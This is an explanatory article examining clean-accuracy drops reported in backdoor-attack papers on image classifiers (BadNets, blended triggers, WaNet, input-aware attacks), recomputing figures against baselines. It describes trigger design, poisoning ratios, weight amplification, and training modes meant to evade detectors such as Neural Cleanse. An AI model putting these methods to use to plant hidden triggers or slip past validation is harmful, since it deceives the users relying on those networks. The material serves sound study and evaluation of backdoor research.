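# Clean-accuracy drops reported for backdoor attacks on image classifiers

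## What a clean-accuracy drop measures

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a particular pattern, it gives the label an attacker chose in advance. Attackers plant this behaviour by tampering with the training pictures, running the training themselves, or altering the finished network's weights. Researchers have proposed many such attacks since 2017, and their papers usually report how often the pattern produces the attacker's label and how accurate the network remains on ordinary pictures.

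Papers on backdoor attacks tend to describe the drop in clean accuracy as negligible, and often claim it is below one percentage point. Whether that is true, and whether a one-point drop is small, depends on which two accuracies they compare.

### A stop sign with a sticker

The best-known example comes from *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to find American traffic signs in photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added extra copies of stop-sign pictures to the training set, each with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign, and labelled these copies as speed limits. The trained network still recognised plain stop signs. But when they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.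 Anyone testing this network on ordinary road photographs would find nothing odd, because none of the signs in them has a Post-it note on it.

The yellow square is the *trigger*, the pattern or image change that activates the backdoor. "Speed limit" is the *target class*, the class the attacker wants the classifier to assign to triggered images. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class.

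The *poisoning ratio* is the share of training images that carry the trigger, and it depends on whether the attacker keeps the original images. Gu and colleagues kept them and added triggered copies. Adding 5,000 copies to a 50,000-image training set gives a ratio of 5,000 in 55,000, or 9.1%. Overwriting 5,000 originals instead gives 10%, but it also removes 5,000 clean images from training, which could lower accuracy on clean images for a reason that has little to do with the trigger.

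The stop-sign attack makes the classifier label triggered images of one class as one other class. In an *all-to-one* attack, the classifier labels triggered images of every class as a single target class. In an *all-to-all* attack, it labels triggered images of each class as the next class. In the version Gu and colleagues built for handwritten digits, a triggered 3 is labeled as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5.

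Attacks also differ in what the attacker controls, and *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks in one codebase, sorts them on this basis. In a *data-poisoning attack*, the attacker changes only the training data, and the victim trains the network. In a *training-controlled attack*, the attacker also runs the training and can fit the trigger and the weights to each other. BadNets-style patches are data poisoning, and so is the blended attack, which mixes a faint image into the whole picture. WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, and the input-aware attack, which makes a different trigger for each picture, are training-controlled. A *clean-label attack* is a data-poisoning attack that puts triggers only on images already in the target class, so every label stays correct and passes inspection.

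### The subtraction

*Clean accuracy* is the share of untriggered test images that a network classifies correctly. On its own the figure says nothing about what the backdoor cost. For that one needs a *clean baseline*, the clean accuracy of a model trained without the backdoor, ideally by the same recipe. The clean-accuracy drop is the difference in percentage points:

clean-accuracy drop = clean baseline − clean accuracy of the backdoored model

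If the baseline is 93.6% and the backdoored model scores 93.0%, the drop is 0.6 points. Negative drops also occur. If the backdoored model scores 93.9%, the drop is −0.3 points.

Terms vary from paper to paper. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), "clean accuracy" means the baseline, and "backdoor accuracy", which a reader could easily mistake for the attack success rate, means the backdoored model's accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the paper's attack lowers the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network from 86.8% to 78.3%, a drop of 8.5 points. For a vision transformer, a different type of network, accuracy on the same dataset drops by only 0.2 points, from 97.5% to 97.3%. The paper concludes that the attack preserves clean performance in both cases, which is a good reason to calculate the drop oneself.

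A clean-accuracy drop depends on the baseline as much as on the backdoored model's score. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of trigger designs that reports a measure called "clean accuracy drop", uses the mean accuracy of all its clean models as the baseline, which is safer than relying on a single model. It is harder to guarantee that the clean and backdoored models share the same training settings when the attacker runs the training. In some of their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and the mini-batch size (how far each training update moves the weights, and how many images go into it) to get training on the poisoned data to converge. A network trained that way differs from its baseline in both the backdoor and the settings, so the measured drop combines the effects of both.

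### Why an attacker wants the drop to be small

The main reason is that users test the networks they receive. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a network design and a training set to an outside trainer and receives trained weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they measure the network's accuracy on a held-out validation set that the trainer has never had access to. The user accepts the network if its accuracy reaches a threshold, *a\**, and rejects it otherwise. The threshold can come from the user's knowledge of the task, a service agreement, or the accuracy of a simpler model that the user trained in-house.

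Gu and colleagues contrast their attack with an earlier, cruder one on collaborative training, in which poisoning 10% of the data caused a target class to be misclassified 99% of the time. Those errors weren't limited to images containing a trigger, so a validation set would reveal them immediately.

The threshold turns into a limit on the drop with one line of algebra. The backdoored model's clean accuracy has to be at least *a\**, so:

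clean-accuracy drop ≤ clean baseline − *a\**

If a traffic-sign network would score 98.11% without a backdoor, a user who requires 97% accuracy leaves the attacker room for a drop of 1.11 points, and a user who requires 95% leaves room for 3.11. The user never learns the size of the drop, because they have only one score and a threshold, with no backdoor-free version to compare. The attacker has no access to the validation images and may not know the threshold, so the safest course is to keep the drop as close to zero as possible.

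In practice, a user's minimum accuracy could allow a large drop. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, Wu and colleagues got 44.94% from a clean VGG19-BN network and 57.81% from a clean PreAct-ResNet18. A user who took the first score as the minimum for the second network would accept a drop of almost 13 points. Keeping the drop below one point is therefore a much stricter standard than some users would enforce, though a user with good records of past training runs might enforce something close to it. In data poisoning, the victims train the network themselves, so they have no delivered model to reject, but a lower score than expected may still lead them to check their data.

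The drop also bears on whether a hidden conditional behaviour reduces a network's ordinary capability. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, argue that it need not, because a learner with spare capacity can fit the true classifier on ordinary inputs and a second one chosen by the attacker on triggered inputs. Their proofs concern idealised learning problems, so they explain how a drop near zero is possible but do not predict the drop for any particular image network.

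### What one point is worth on each dataset

Five datasets appear often. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs of animals, vehicles and other everyday things, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has photographs of 43 kinds of road sign. ImageNet is much larger. The version researchers normally use has 1,000 classes, and its 50,000 validation images serve as the test set. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images.

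The table gives the sizes of the four smaller datasets and the clean baselines that Wu and colleagues measured with PreAct-ResNet18, a common 18-layer network, using only basic training settings. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Dataset | Classes | Test images | Clean baseline | Error rate before and after losing one point | Relative rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
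| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10,000 | 93.65% | 6.35% → 7.35% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10,000 | 70.97% | 29.03% → 30.03% | 3% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 12,630 | 98.11% | 1.89% → 2.89% | 53% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 10,000 | 57.81% | 42.19% → 43.19% | 2% |

On GTSRB, the clean network misclassifies about 239 of the 12,630 test images. A one-point drop in accuracy adds 126 errors, an increase of about 53%. On Tiny ImageNet, the clean network misclassifies 4,219 images, and a one-point drop adds 100, an increase of about 2%. Only the drop in points matters to a user with a fixed threshold, but the relative increase is more informative for someone affected by the errors. Some "negligible" drops look larger by this measure. For example, a 0.9-point drop on GTSRB is below the usual one-point threshold but increases the number of misread signs by 48%.

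The relative increase in errors depends on the network as well as the dataset. *SoK* reports a clean accuracy of 83.96% for a ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, about 26 points above the PreAct-ResNet18 baseline in the table. Losing one point from 83.96% raises errors by about 6%. A drop should always be reported with its baseline, because readers can't calculate the relative increase from the dataset and the drop alone.

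The percentage sign can also be ambiguous. If accuracy on Tiny ImageNet "fell by 1%", it could have lost one percentage point, from 57.81% to 56.81%, or one per cent of the original score, from 57.81% to 57.23%. The second loss is only a little over half the first. On GTSRB the two readings give 97.11% and 97.13%, so the ambiguity makes little difference. In papers on backdoors, "%" mostly means points. For example, when Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US traffic-sign network on Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% against a baseline of 72.7%, and they called this 2.2% higher. That is a relative gain of 3%, or a drop of −2.2 points in the terms used here.

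### Averages and single classes

All these figures are averages over a whole test set, and a backdoor may affect some classes more than others. The more classes a dataset has, the less each one affects the average. Suppose a network gets every picture of one class wrong, the class is of average size and difficulty, and nothing else changes. With the baselines in the table, accuracy drops by 9.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on GTSRB, and both drops would stand out. The drop is only 0.71 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.29 on Tiny ImageNet, where a network could get three such classes entirely wrong and still lose less than one point. On ImageNet, no single class can account for more than a tenth of a point.

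The traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues include a milder case of the same thing. When the trigger was a sticker with a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 points on average but by 12 points on speed-limit signs. (The printed averages fit a weighting of the three classes in which speed-limit signs count for a little under a quarter rather than a third, presumably because the test set has fewer of them.) Speed-limit signs were also the target class in that attack, and a reader who saw only the average would have no reason to check them.

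There is some theoretical reason to expect the average to move less than its parts. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved exactly a case far simpler than any image network: two classes of points with normally distributed noise, and a single artificial neuron that learns to tell them apart. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a trigger and relabels it as the other. Clean accuracy then comes out as

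clean accuracy = Φ(S) + O(π²)

where Φ(S) is the accuracy of the best clean classifier, and S is the strength of the class signal relative to the noise. The formula has no term proportional to π. What remains shrinks with the square of the poisoned fraction, so for small fractions, an attacker who poisons a tenth as much data pays roughly a hundredth of the drop.

The term is missing because, to first order, the poison moves the two clean classes by opposite amounts relative to the decision boundary, so one class gains about as much accuracy as the other loses. The average barely changes, even though the accuracy of each class does. Only experiments can show how far this cancellation carries over to networks with millions of weights and dozens of classes, but the possibility is a good reason to ask for per-class figures, which most papers leave out.

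## BadNets and blended triggers in the first papers

Unusually, the BadNets paper reports accuracy class by class for most of its experiments, so readers can check the figures behind the averages. The claim that a backdoor lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point seems to come from the paper's introduction, where it refers to one kind of sticker on one set of traffic signs. Gu and colleagues' other results range from small gains to a loss of 3.6 points, and the loss exceeds 13 points when they amplify the backdoor.

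### Triggered copies with new labels

The user specifies the network's architecture (the number, type and size of the layers), so the attacker can choose only the weights. The user would notice if the attacker added a separate trigger detector and a final layer that replaces the network's answer whenever the detector fires. One ordinary network therefore has to classify images and also change its answer when the trigger is present.

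Gu and colleagues find such weights by adding relabelled, triggered copies of random training images to the training set and retraining the network, as in the stop-sign attack. A handwritten 3 might appear twice, once plain with the label 3 and once with a bright dot in the corner and the label 8. The dot is the only difference, so the network can fit both labels only by learning to use it. Every plain image keeps its correct label, which is the main reason to expect little loss of clean accuracy.

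### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The baseline network, which had two convolutional layers (which scan the picture for local patterns) and two fully connected layers, reached 99.5% clean accuracy. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in all the original pictures. This matters for clean accuracy because an unmodified test image that happened to contain the trigger would probably get the attacker's label and count as an error.

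They then ran the attack for each of the 90 ways of relabelling one digit as another, with the single pixel as the trigger. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 points above the baseline's, and in some cases 0.05 points below it. In the 2019 journal version, Gu and colleagues give the range of error rates as 0.45% to 0.67%, against 0.5% for the clean network. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the worst of the 90 attacks added about 17 mistakes to the baseline's 50, an increase of about a third that hardly changes the accuracy because the task is so easy.

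In the all-to-all attack, clean error averaged 0.48%, slightly below the baseline's 0.50%. Error rose on some digits and fell on others. On 4s it went from 0.20% to 0.40%, and on 9s from 1.19% to 0.99%. With about 1,000 test images per digit, each of these changes amounts to two images, too few to distinguish from chance.

The poisoning ratio has a more visible effect. Gu and colleagues plotted error rates for training sets in which triggered copies made up 10%, 33% and 50% of the images. As the ratio rose, clean error rose and error on triggered images fell. The plot's axis runs from about 0.5% to 1.1%, so clean accuracy dropped by no more than about 0.6 points, even at the 50% ratio.

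These drops are all measured against a clean baseline with the same architecture and original images. The comparison is imperfect because some of the attacks needed different training settings and the paper gives only one baseline score.

### Traffic signs and the "less than 1%" claim

The traffic-sign system is a detector, so it has to find each sign as well as classify it. It uses Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of a street photograph that might contain something, then labels each region as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign, a warning sign or no sign. Gu and colleagues give one accuracy figure per class, which doesn't separate signs the network missed from signs it misclassified. *BadDet*, a later paper on backdoored detectors, treats making an object disappear and changing its class as different attacks and develops metrics for each. The BadNets traffic-sign figures are therefore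 only loosely comparable with drops for networks that classify single cropped images.

The dataset has 8,612 images, each with boxes marking where the signs are. Gu and colleagues used the boxes to paste a sticker on each sign they wanted to poison, scaling it to the sign's size but not tilting it to match the sign's angle. The sticker was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. For each sticker, they trained one network to read stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs and another to give any stickered sign a randomly chosen wrong label. They published results for four of these six networks. The table gives the clean accuracy of those four in per cent, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

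| Class | Clean baseline | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower | Yellow square, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 89.7 | 87.8 (1.9) | 88.4 (1.3) | 89.9 (−0.2) | 87.8 (1.9) |
| Speed limit | 88.3 | 82.9 (5.4) | 76.3 (12.0) | 84.7 (3.6) | 83.2 (5.1) |
| Warning | 91.0 | 93.3 (−2.3) | 91.4 (−0.4) | 93.1 (−2.1) | 87.1 (3.9) |
| Average | 90.0 | 89.3 (0.7) | 87.1 (2.9) | 90.2 (−0.2) | 86.4 (3.6) |

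In their introduction, Gu and colleagues write that a network can reliably recognise triggers such as a yellow Post-it note "with less than 1% drop in accuracy" on clean images. The drop is below 1% for the flower, and for the yellow square when it turns stop signs into speed-limit signs. It is at least 1% for the bomb, and for the yellow square when the attacker wants random wrong labels, although the paper describes that network's average accuracy as only marginally lower than the baseline's. The 2019 version limits the claim to stop signs with a yellow Post-it note, which the results support.

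The yellow square's 0.7-point drop is an average of much larger changes in individual classes. The reported averages are consistent with a test set of about 30% stop signs, 23% speed-limit signs and 47% warning signs. With those weights, the yellow-square network's losses on stop signs and speed-limit signs lower its average by 1.8 points, and its gain on warning signs raises it by 1.1. If each class counted equally, the drop would be 4.3 points for the bomb, 0.4 for the flower and 1.7 for the yellow square, so the yellow square's drop would exceed one point.

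(The weights also help with an inconsistency. In the table for the random-label attack, the baseline for stop signs is 87.8% rather than 89.7%, though the baseline average is still 90.0%. Only 89.7% reproduces that average. The lower figure is identical to the backdoored network's score next to it, so it is probably a copying error, and the table above uses 89.7% throughout.)

With the bomb sticker, the error rate on speed-limit signs rises from 11.7% to 23.7%. The network may get worse at real speed-limit signs because the class also has to cover stop signs with bombs on them, but this is a single training run, and a second set of results from the same authors looks quite different.

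### The authors' own re-run

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published these later figures with their code. They warn that the implementation and the split into training and test images differ slightly from the paper's, and describe the results as pretty close. The success rates are indeed close, at 91% to 92%. The clean-accuracy drops are not. These are the drops in points for the attack that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs:

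| Class | Clean baseline | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 89.1% | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Speed limit | 83.3% | 1.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Warning | 91.8% | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The bomb trigger's 12-point loss on speed-limit signs has become a small gain. The "less than 1%" claim was about the yellow square, which now lowers clean accuracy by more than one point in every class, so its average drop exceeds one point under any class weighting. With the weights inferred from the paper, the average would be about 1.6 points. The yellow square previously caused one of the smaller drops and now causes the largest.

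The clean network also changed, with accuracy on speed-limit signs 5 points lower than in the paper. This is nearly as large as the 5.4 points the paper's yellow-square network lost on the same class. A different implementation and data split can therefore change accuracy on a single class about as much as some of the losses one might blame on the trigger.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), a paper on removing backdoors by deleting inactive neurons and then retraining, used this dataset with 1,724 test images. On a test set of about that size, the standard error of a 90% score is around 0.7 points, as large as the yellow square's average drop in the original paper. For speed-limit signs alone, perhaps 390 images, it is closer to 2 points. The bomb's 12-point drop is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, but the standard error doesn't include differences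 between training runs, and none of these experiments repeats a run to measure them.

Liu and colleagues also rebuilt the random-label attack with the Post-it note. They added a triggered copy of every training image, so half of the enlarged training set carried the trigger, and got a clean accuracy of 85%. They report no clean baseline alongside it. Compared with the 90.0% from the BadNets paper, this would be a drop of 5 points, but the two numbers come from different set-ups, so some of the gap may not be due to the backdoor. The BadNets figures and the re-run are better evidence, despite the noise, because each has its own baseline from the same detector.

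### Swedish signs and a louder backdoor

Many users download a trained network and adapt it to their own task, which is called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in a US traffic-sign network would survive this. They kept its convolutional layers, enlarged the last layer from three classes to five, and retrained all the fully connected layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs. For a matched baseline, they did the same with a US network that had no backdoor.

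The backdoored network's gain of 2.2 points over the 72.7% baseline combines much larger changes in individual classes. Accuracy rose by 13.7 points on mandatory signs, from 55.3% to 69.0%, and by 4.5 on information signs. It fell by 4.6 points on warning signs and 3.9 on prohibitory signs. A backdoor in a US network has no obvious way to improve recognition of Swedish mandatory signs, so ordinary variation between training runs probably explains much of these changes. If so, a change of 2.2 points in either direction can't be attributed to the backdoor.

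On triggered Swedish signs, the backdoored network was 61.6% accurate, compared with 70.2% for the network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the US network's last convolutional layer that seemed to fire only when the trigger was present. To strengthen the effect, they multiplied the weights feeding into these neurons by a factor *k* before handing the network over for retraining. The attacker wants low accuracy on triggered signs. The drops in the table are measured from the 72.7% baseline.

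| *k* | Clean accuracy | Clean-accuracy drop | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 74.9% | −2.2 | 61.6% |
| 10 | 71.3% | 1.4 | 49.7% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 4.4 | 45.1% |
| 30 | 65.3% | 7.4 | 40.5% |
| 50 | 62.4% | 10.3 | 34.3% |
| 70 | 60.8% | 11.9 | 32.8% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 13.3 | 30.8% |

Clean accuracy falls with each increase in the multiplier, which suggests that the backdoor neurons are not quite as specialised as they look. A neuron that is inactive on all clean images would stay inactive after scaling (in the journal version, Gu and colleagues say they scaled the biases as well as the weights), so clean accuracy shouldn't fall. Presumably these neurons respond slightly to ordinary signs, and the multiplier makes that response large enough to interfere with classification.

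Gu and colleagues highlight *k* = 20, reporting that it lowers clean accuracy by 3% and accuracy on triggered images by more than 25%. The 3% doesn't match the drop in clean accuracy from either the 72.7% baseline, which is 4.4 points, or the unamplified backdoored network, which is 6.6. The only figure in the table 3 points above the *k* = 20 result is the one for *k* = 10. An attacker would have to stop at about *k* = 10 to keep the drop near one point, and accuracy on triggered signs is still close to 50% there.

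### The blended attack on face recognition

A yellow square is easy to spot if someone looks through the training images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, wanted a trigger that people would overlook, and one that an attacker could plant without knowing the network or having access to the rest of the training data. Their blended attack mixes a pattern *k* into a photograph *x*, pixel by pixel:

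blended image = α · *k* + (1 − α) · *x*

The blend ratio α runs from 0, which leaves the photograph unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the pattern. Pixel values range from 0 to 255. If a pixel is 100 in the photograph and 255 in the pattern, α = 0.2 gives 131, which is a visible change. α = 0.02 gives 103, and at that ratio no pixel can change by more than about 5. The attacker can use a small α for the training images, which someone might inspect, and a larger one later to trigger the backdoor more reliably.

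Chen and colleagues tested blended triggers on about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. The triggers were a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise. For each attack, they blended one of these patterns into between 115 and 1,154 additional photographs, labelled them all as one target person and added them to the training set. The largest addition was only about 0.2% of the images, far below the ratios in the digit experiments.

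The clean baseline was DeepID, a nine-layer face-recognition network trained from scratch, which reached 97.83% accuracy. The backdoored networks used the same design and training routine, so their accuracy can be compared directly with this baseline. The table gives their clean accuracy in per cent by the number of poisoned images, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

| Pattern and training α | 115 images | 230 images | 577 images | 1,154 images |
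|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, 0.02 | 97.26 (0.57) | 97.19 (0.64) | 97.13 (0.70) | 95.59 (2.24) |
| Hello Kitty, 0.05 | 97.73 (0.10) | 97.62 (0.21) | 97.61 (0.22) | 97.22 (0.61) |
| Noise, 0.1 | 97.81 (0.02) | 97.59 (0.24) | 97.49 (0.34) | 96.91 (0.92) |
| Noise, 0.2 | 97.82 (0.01) | 97.90 (−0.07) | 97.73 (0.10) | 97.72 (0.11) |

Fifteen of the 16 drops are below one point, so the blended attack supports the common claim much better than BadNets does on traffic signs. Chen and colleagues go further in their summary and say that poisoning did not decrease accuracy. But 15 of the 16 networks scored below the baseline, which suggests that either the baseline run was unusually accurate or poisoning reduced accuracy somewhat.

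Another experiment helps to separate these possibilities. They added five poisoned images, all noisy copies of one photograph, and repeated this ten times with 100% success. Clean accuracy ranged from 97.50% to 97.85%. Five images among 600,000 can hardly have affected how well the model recognized everyone else, so this range is a fair guide to the ordinary variation between runs, and the baseline of 97.83% is near the top of it. A drop of 0.3 points or less is therefore very weak evidence that the poisoning reduced accuracy. Six of the 16 drops are above half a point, which is harder to attribute to ordinary variation. Four of these are all the results for the faintest Hello Kitty, and the other two are for 1,154 images with the weaker of the remaining blends.

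For each pattern, the fainter trigger reduced clean accuracy more. Chen and colleagues don't discuss why, but it may be because a photograph with 2% of a cartoon mixed into it is almost an ordinary photograph with the wrong label. If the network can't easily detect the trigger, it learns to identify nearly normal faces as the target person. A stronger pattern helps it distinguish the poisoned images from the clean ones. If so, the attacker has to balance hiding the trigger against hiding the drop in accuracy. The tradeoff is mild in these experiments, though. With the faintest Hello Kitty in training and α = 0.2 at test time, 577 poisoned images give an attack success rate of 99.89% and lower clean accuracy by 0.70 points. Doubling the number of images raises attack success by 0.03 points and lowers clean accuracy by another 1.54 points.

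Two details of the scoring affect how these numbers compare with others. Chen and colleagues count a prediction only if the network gives it a probability above 0.85, as a security system might, and treat the rest as "not sure". Some of the 2.24 points may therefore come from faces that the network still recognised, but less confidently. They also trained for 450 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version with the best score on the test set, which slightly inflates the accuracies. If they did this for both clean and backdoored networks, most of the effect cancels out in the drop.

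The average could also hide a complete failure on one person. Each person has ten of the 12,830 test photographs, so a network that no longer recognised the target person at all would lose only 0.08 points. There is some reason to worry about this, because Chen and colleagues balanced the classes by drawing 90 images per person in each epoch. A typical person has fewer than 500 photographs, so if the 1,154 poisoned images went into the same draw, they would outnumber the target's real photographs by more than two to one. The paper gives no accuracy for the target person. The 2.24-point drop is a net loss of about 287 photographs, of which at most ten can be the target's, so nearly all of that loss was on photographs of other people.

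Chen and colleagues also tried less abstract triggers. They pasted glasses onto the faces, either solid or blended in at α = 0.2, and got clean accuracies between 97.50% and 98.00%. Against the same baseline, the change ranges from a 0.17-point gain to a 0.33-point drop, about the same range as for the five-image attacks. For real glasses, which five friends wore in front of a camera, they say that clean accuracy did not change but give no figures. They say the same about attacks on VGG-Face, a larger network on which they retrained only the final layer. They report a clean baseline of 99.56% for that network but no scores for the backdoored versions, so the drop cannot be calculated.

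In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues put a sunglasses trigger on the faces of 180 people from the same collection. They report 97.8% clean accuracy and 100% attack success, but no clean network for comparison. The 0.03-point difference from the DeepID baseline of 97.83% is not a measured drop, because they used only 100 images per person and a different split.

Researchers now mostly quote CIFAR-10 and GTSRB results for both attacks. Neither original paper tested on those datasets or on ImageNet, so the figures for them come from other people's re-implementations, including the one in BackdoorBench.

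## WaNet and input-aware attacks in their authors' own experiments

Nguyen and Tran designed both WaNet and the input-aware attack, and tested them on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with PreAct-ResNet18, the network used for the baselines in the first section. They report the clean accuracy of every backdoored network but never that of a clean one, so neither paper gives a clean-accuracy drop. Later papers supply baselines, and with the best of these, the drop is between about 0.1 and 0.9 points.

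### A warp as the trigger

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight distortion of the whole image as its trigger. The attacker picks a random displacement for each point on a 4-by-4 grid over the image, then interpolates between the points to get a smooth displacement for every pixel. The attacker generates this warp once and applies it to every image that will carry the trigger. It makes a round traffic sign look very slightly lopsided.

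During training, each image goes through one of three modes, chosen at random. In clean mode (70% probability), the network gets the plain image and its correct label. In attack mode (10%), it gets the warped image and the target class. In noise mode (20%), it gets the image with a randomly perturbed version of the warp, and the correct label. The poisoning ratio is therefore 10%, but 30% of the images the network trains on are distorted.

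The noise mode is there to avoid detection. Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained without it learned to respond to pixel-level traces of the warping rather than the warp itself. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch that makes a network assign any image to one class, then detected these networks.

The table gives their results in per cent. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, which they sorted into eight classes by three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, mouth slightly open, smiling). Noise-mode accuracy is the share of test images the network still classifies correctly after a randomly perturbed warp is applied to them.

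| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Noise-mode accuracy | Clean accuracy, all-to-all | Attack success rate, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 | 99.44 | 95.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 | 94.43 | 93.36 |
| GTSRB | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 | 99.39 | 98.31 |
| CelebA | 78.99 | 99.33 | 76.74 | 78.73 | 78.58 |

The text of the paper gives the CelebA figure as 79.77%, not 78.99%. The 0.78-point difference is larger than many of the drops researchers report for this attack, and the paper does not make clear which figure is right. Later papers quote 78.99%.

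Switching from all-to-one to all-to-all raises clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and lowers it on MNIST and CelebA. The largest change is the gain of 0.42 points on GTSRB, about 53 test images. There is no obvious reason for a more complicated backdoor to make a network better at reading plain road signs, so this is probably variation between training runs. (The attack success rate falls in every row, most of all on CelebA. An all-to-all backdoor has to work out the true class before it can move to the next one, so it can hardly succeed more often than the network recognises ordinary images.)

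Nguyen and Tran also trained eight networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different random warp. Their clean accuracy was 94.42 ± 0.08%. The 0.08 is probably a standard deviation, which would mean a typical network differed from the mean by about eight of the 10,000 test images.

The network in the main CIFAR-10 experiment scored 94.15%, which looks oddly low next to this repeat. It is 0.27 points below the mean of the eight networks, a gap more than three times their spread. It may have been an unlucky run, or the settings may have changed slightly between the two experiments. Either way, the mean of 94.42% is the better estimate of a WaNet network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, though most later papers that quote the original use 94.15%.

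WaNet also reports a test in which 50 clean and 50 warped images were displayed on a screen and photographed with a phone camera. Accuracy on the clean images was 98%, or 49 out of 50. One image changes the score by two points, so the test is far too small to reveal a drop of the size at issue here.

### A different trigger for every image

A year earlier, Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, had tried another way to evade detection methods, most of which assumed that one fixed trigger works on every image. In the input-aware attack, a second network, the generator, takes each image as input and produces a coloured pattern as its trigger. The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together. A trigger made for one image should not work on another.

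Two additions to training enforce this. One is a *diversity loss*, a penalty on the generator for producing similar patterns for different images:

diversity loss = ‖*x* − *x′*‖ / ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)‖

Here *x* and *x′* are two images, *g*(*x*) and *g*(*x′*) are their patterns, and the bars denote distance. If the patterns are nearly identical, the denominator is close to zero and the penalty is very large.

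The other addition is a *cross-trigger mode*, which serves the same purpose as WaNet's noise mode. In this mode, the network gets an image carrying another image's trigger, with the correct label. Clean mode has a probability of 80%, and attack mode and cross-trigger mode have 10% each. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Dataset and attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Cross-trigger accuracy |
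|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all-to-one | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| GTSRB, all-to-one | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |
| MNIST, all-to-all | 99.46 | 98.47 | 94.34 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 94.49 | 93.16 | 89.40 |
| GTSRB, all-to-all | 98.93 | 98.13 | 94.29 |

With the input-aware attack, all-to-all networks have lower clean accuracy than all-to-one networks on all three datasets, by 0.08 to 0.34 points. On GTSRB the difference is almost as large as WaNet's but in the opposite direction, which is another reason to give little weight to either.

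Cross-trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 6.5 points below clean accuracy, but this is not a clean-accuracy drop, because the test images carry a pattern that a user without the generator would never produce. Some of the errors may be backdoors that fired on the wrong image, and others may come from the pattern covering part of the picture, but the paper doesn't separate the two.

The same caution applies to a test in which Nguyen and Tran degraded the images to see whether the backdoor would still work. Mild smoothing cut accuracy on untriggered CIFAR-10 images from 94.65% to 69.30%, and reducing the colour depth to three bits cut it to 85.81%, while the attack success rate stayed above 98% in both cases. A clean network trained on sharp images would presumably also do badly on blurred ones. Without its accuracy on the smoothed images, we can't tell whether the backdoor contributed to the 25-point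 drop.

### The missing baseline

Nguyen and Tran write in the input-aware paper that their backdoored networks achieve "the same performance on clean data as the benign models do", and in the WaNet paper that the networks classify clean images "like any benign models". They give no benign model's accuracy with either statement, although they evidently had such models, since they plot Neural Cleanse scores for clean and backdoored networks side by side in both papers.

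If the baseline comes from another source, the calculated drop depends heavily on which source is used. With the BackdoorBench baselines from the first section (93.65% on CIFAR-10 and 98.11% on GTSRB), WaNet would have drops of −0.50 and −0.86 points, and the input-aware attack −1.00 and −1.16. Taken at face value, these negative drops would mean that planting a backdoor raises accuracy by up to 1.16 points. More likely, Nguyen and Tran's training recipe is better than the basic settings in BackdoorBench, where both attacks also score lower than in their original papers.

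Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022) provide a closer match in *BppAttack*, a paper on a rival attack that uses reduced colour depth as its trigger. They used the same networks as WaNet and reported clean models alongside it. The clean models scored 99.67% on MNIST, 94.88% on CIFAR-10, 99.31% on GTSRB and 79.14% on CelebA, so WaNet's drops were 0.15, 0.73, 0.34 and 0.15 points.

These drops probably do not come from a controlled comparison. Wang and colleagues say they ran WaNet with its default settings, but all 16 of their WaNet figures (clean accuracies and attack success rates for both kinds of attack) match the original paper's to two decimal places. Fresh training runs would not match that closely, so the figures almost certainly come from the original paper or the original networks, while the baselines come from a different group's training.

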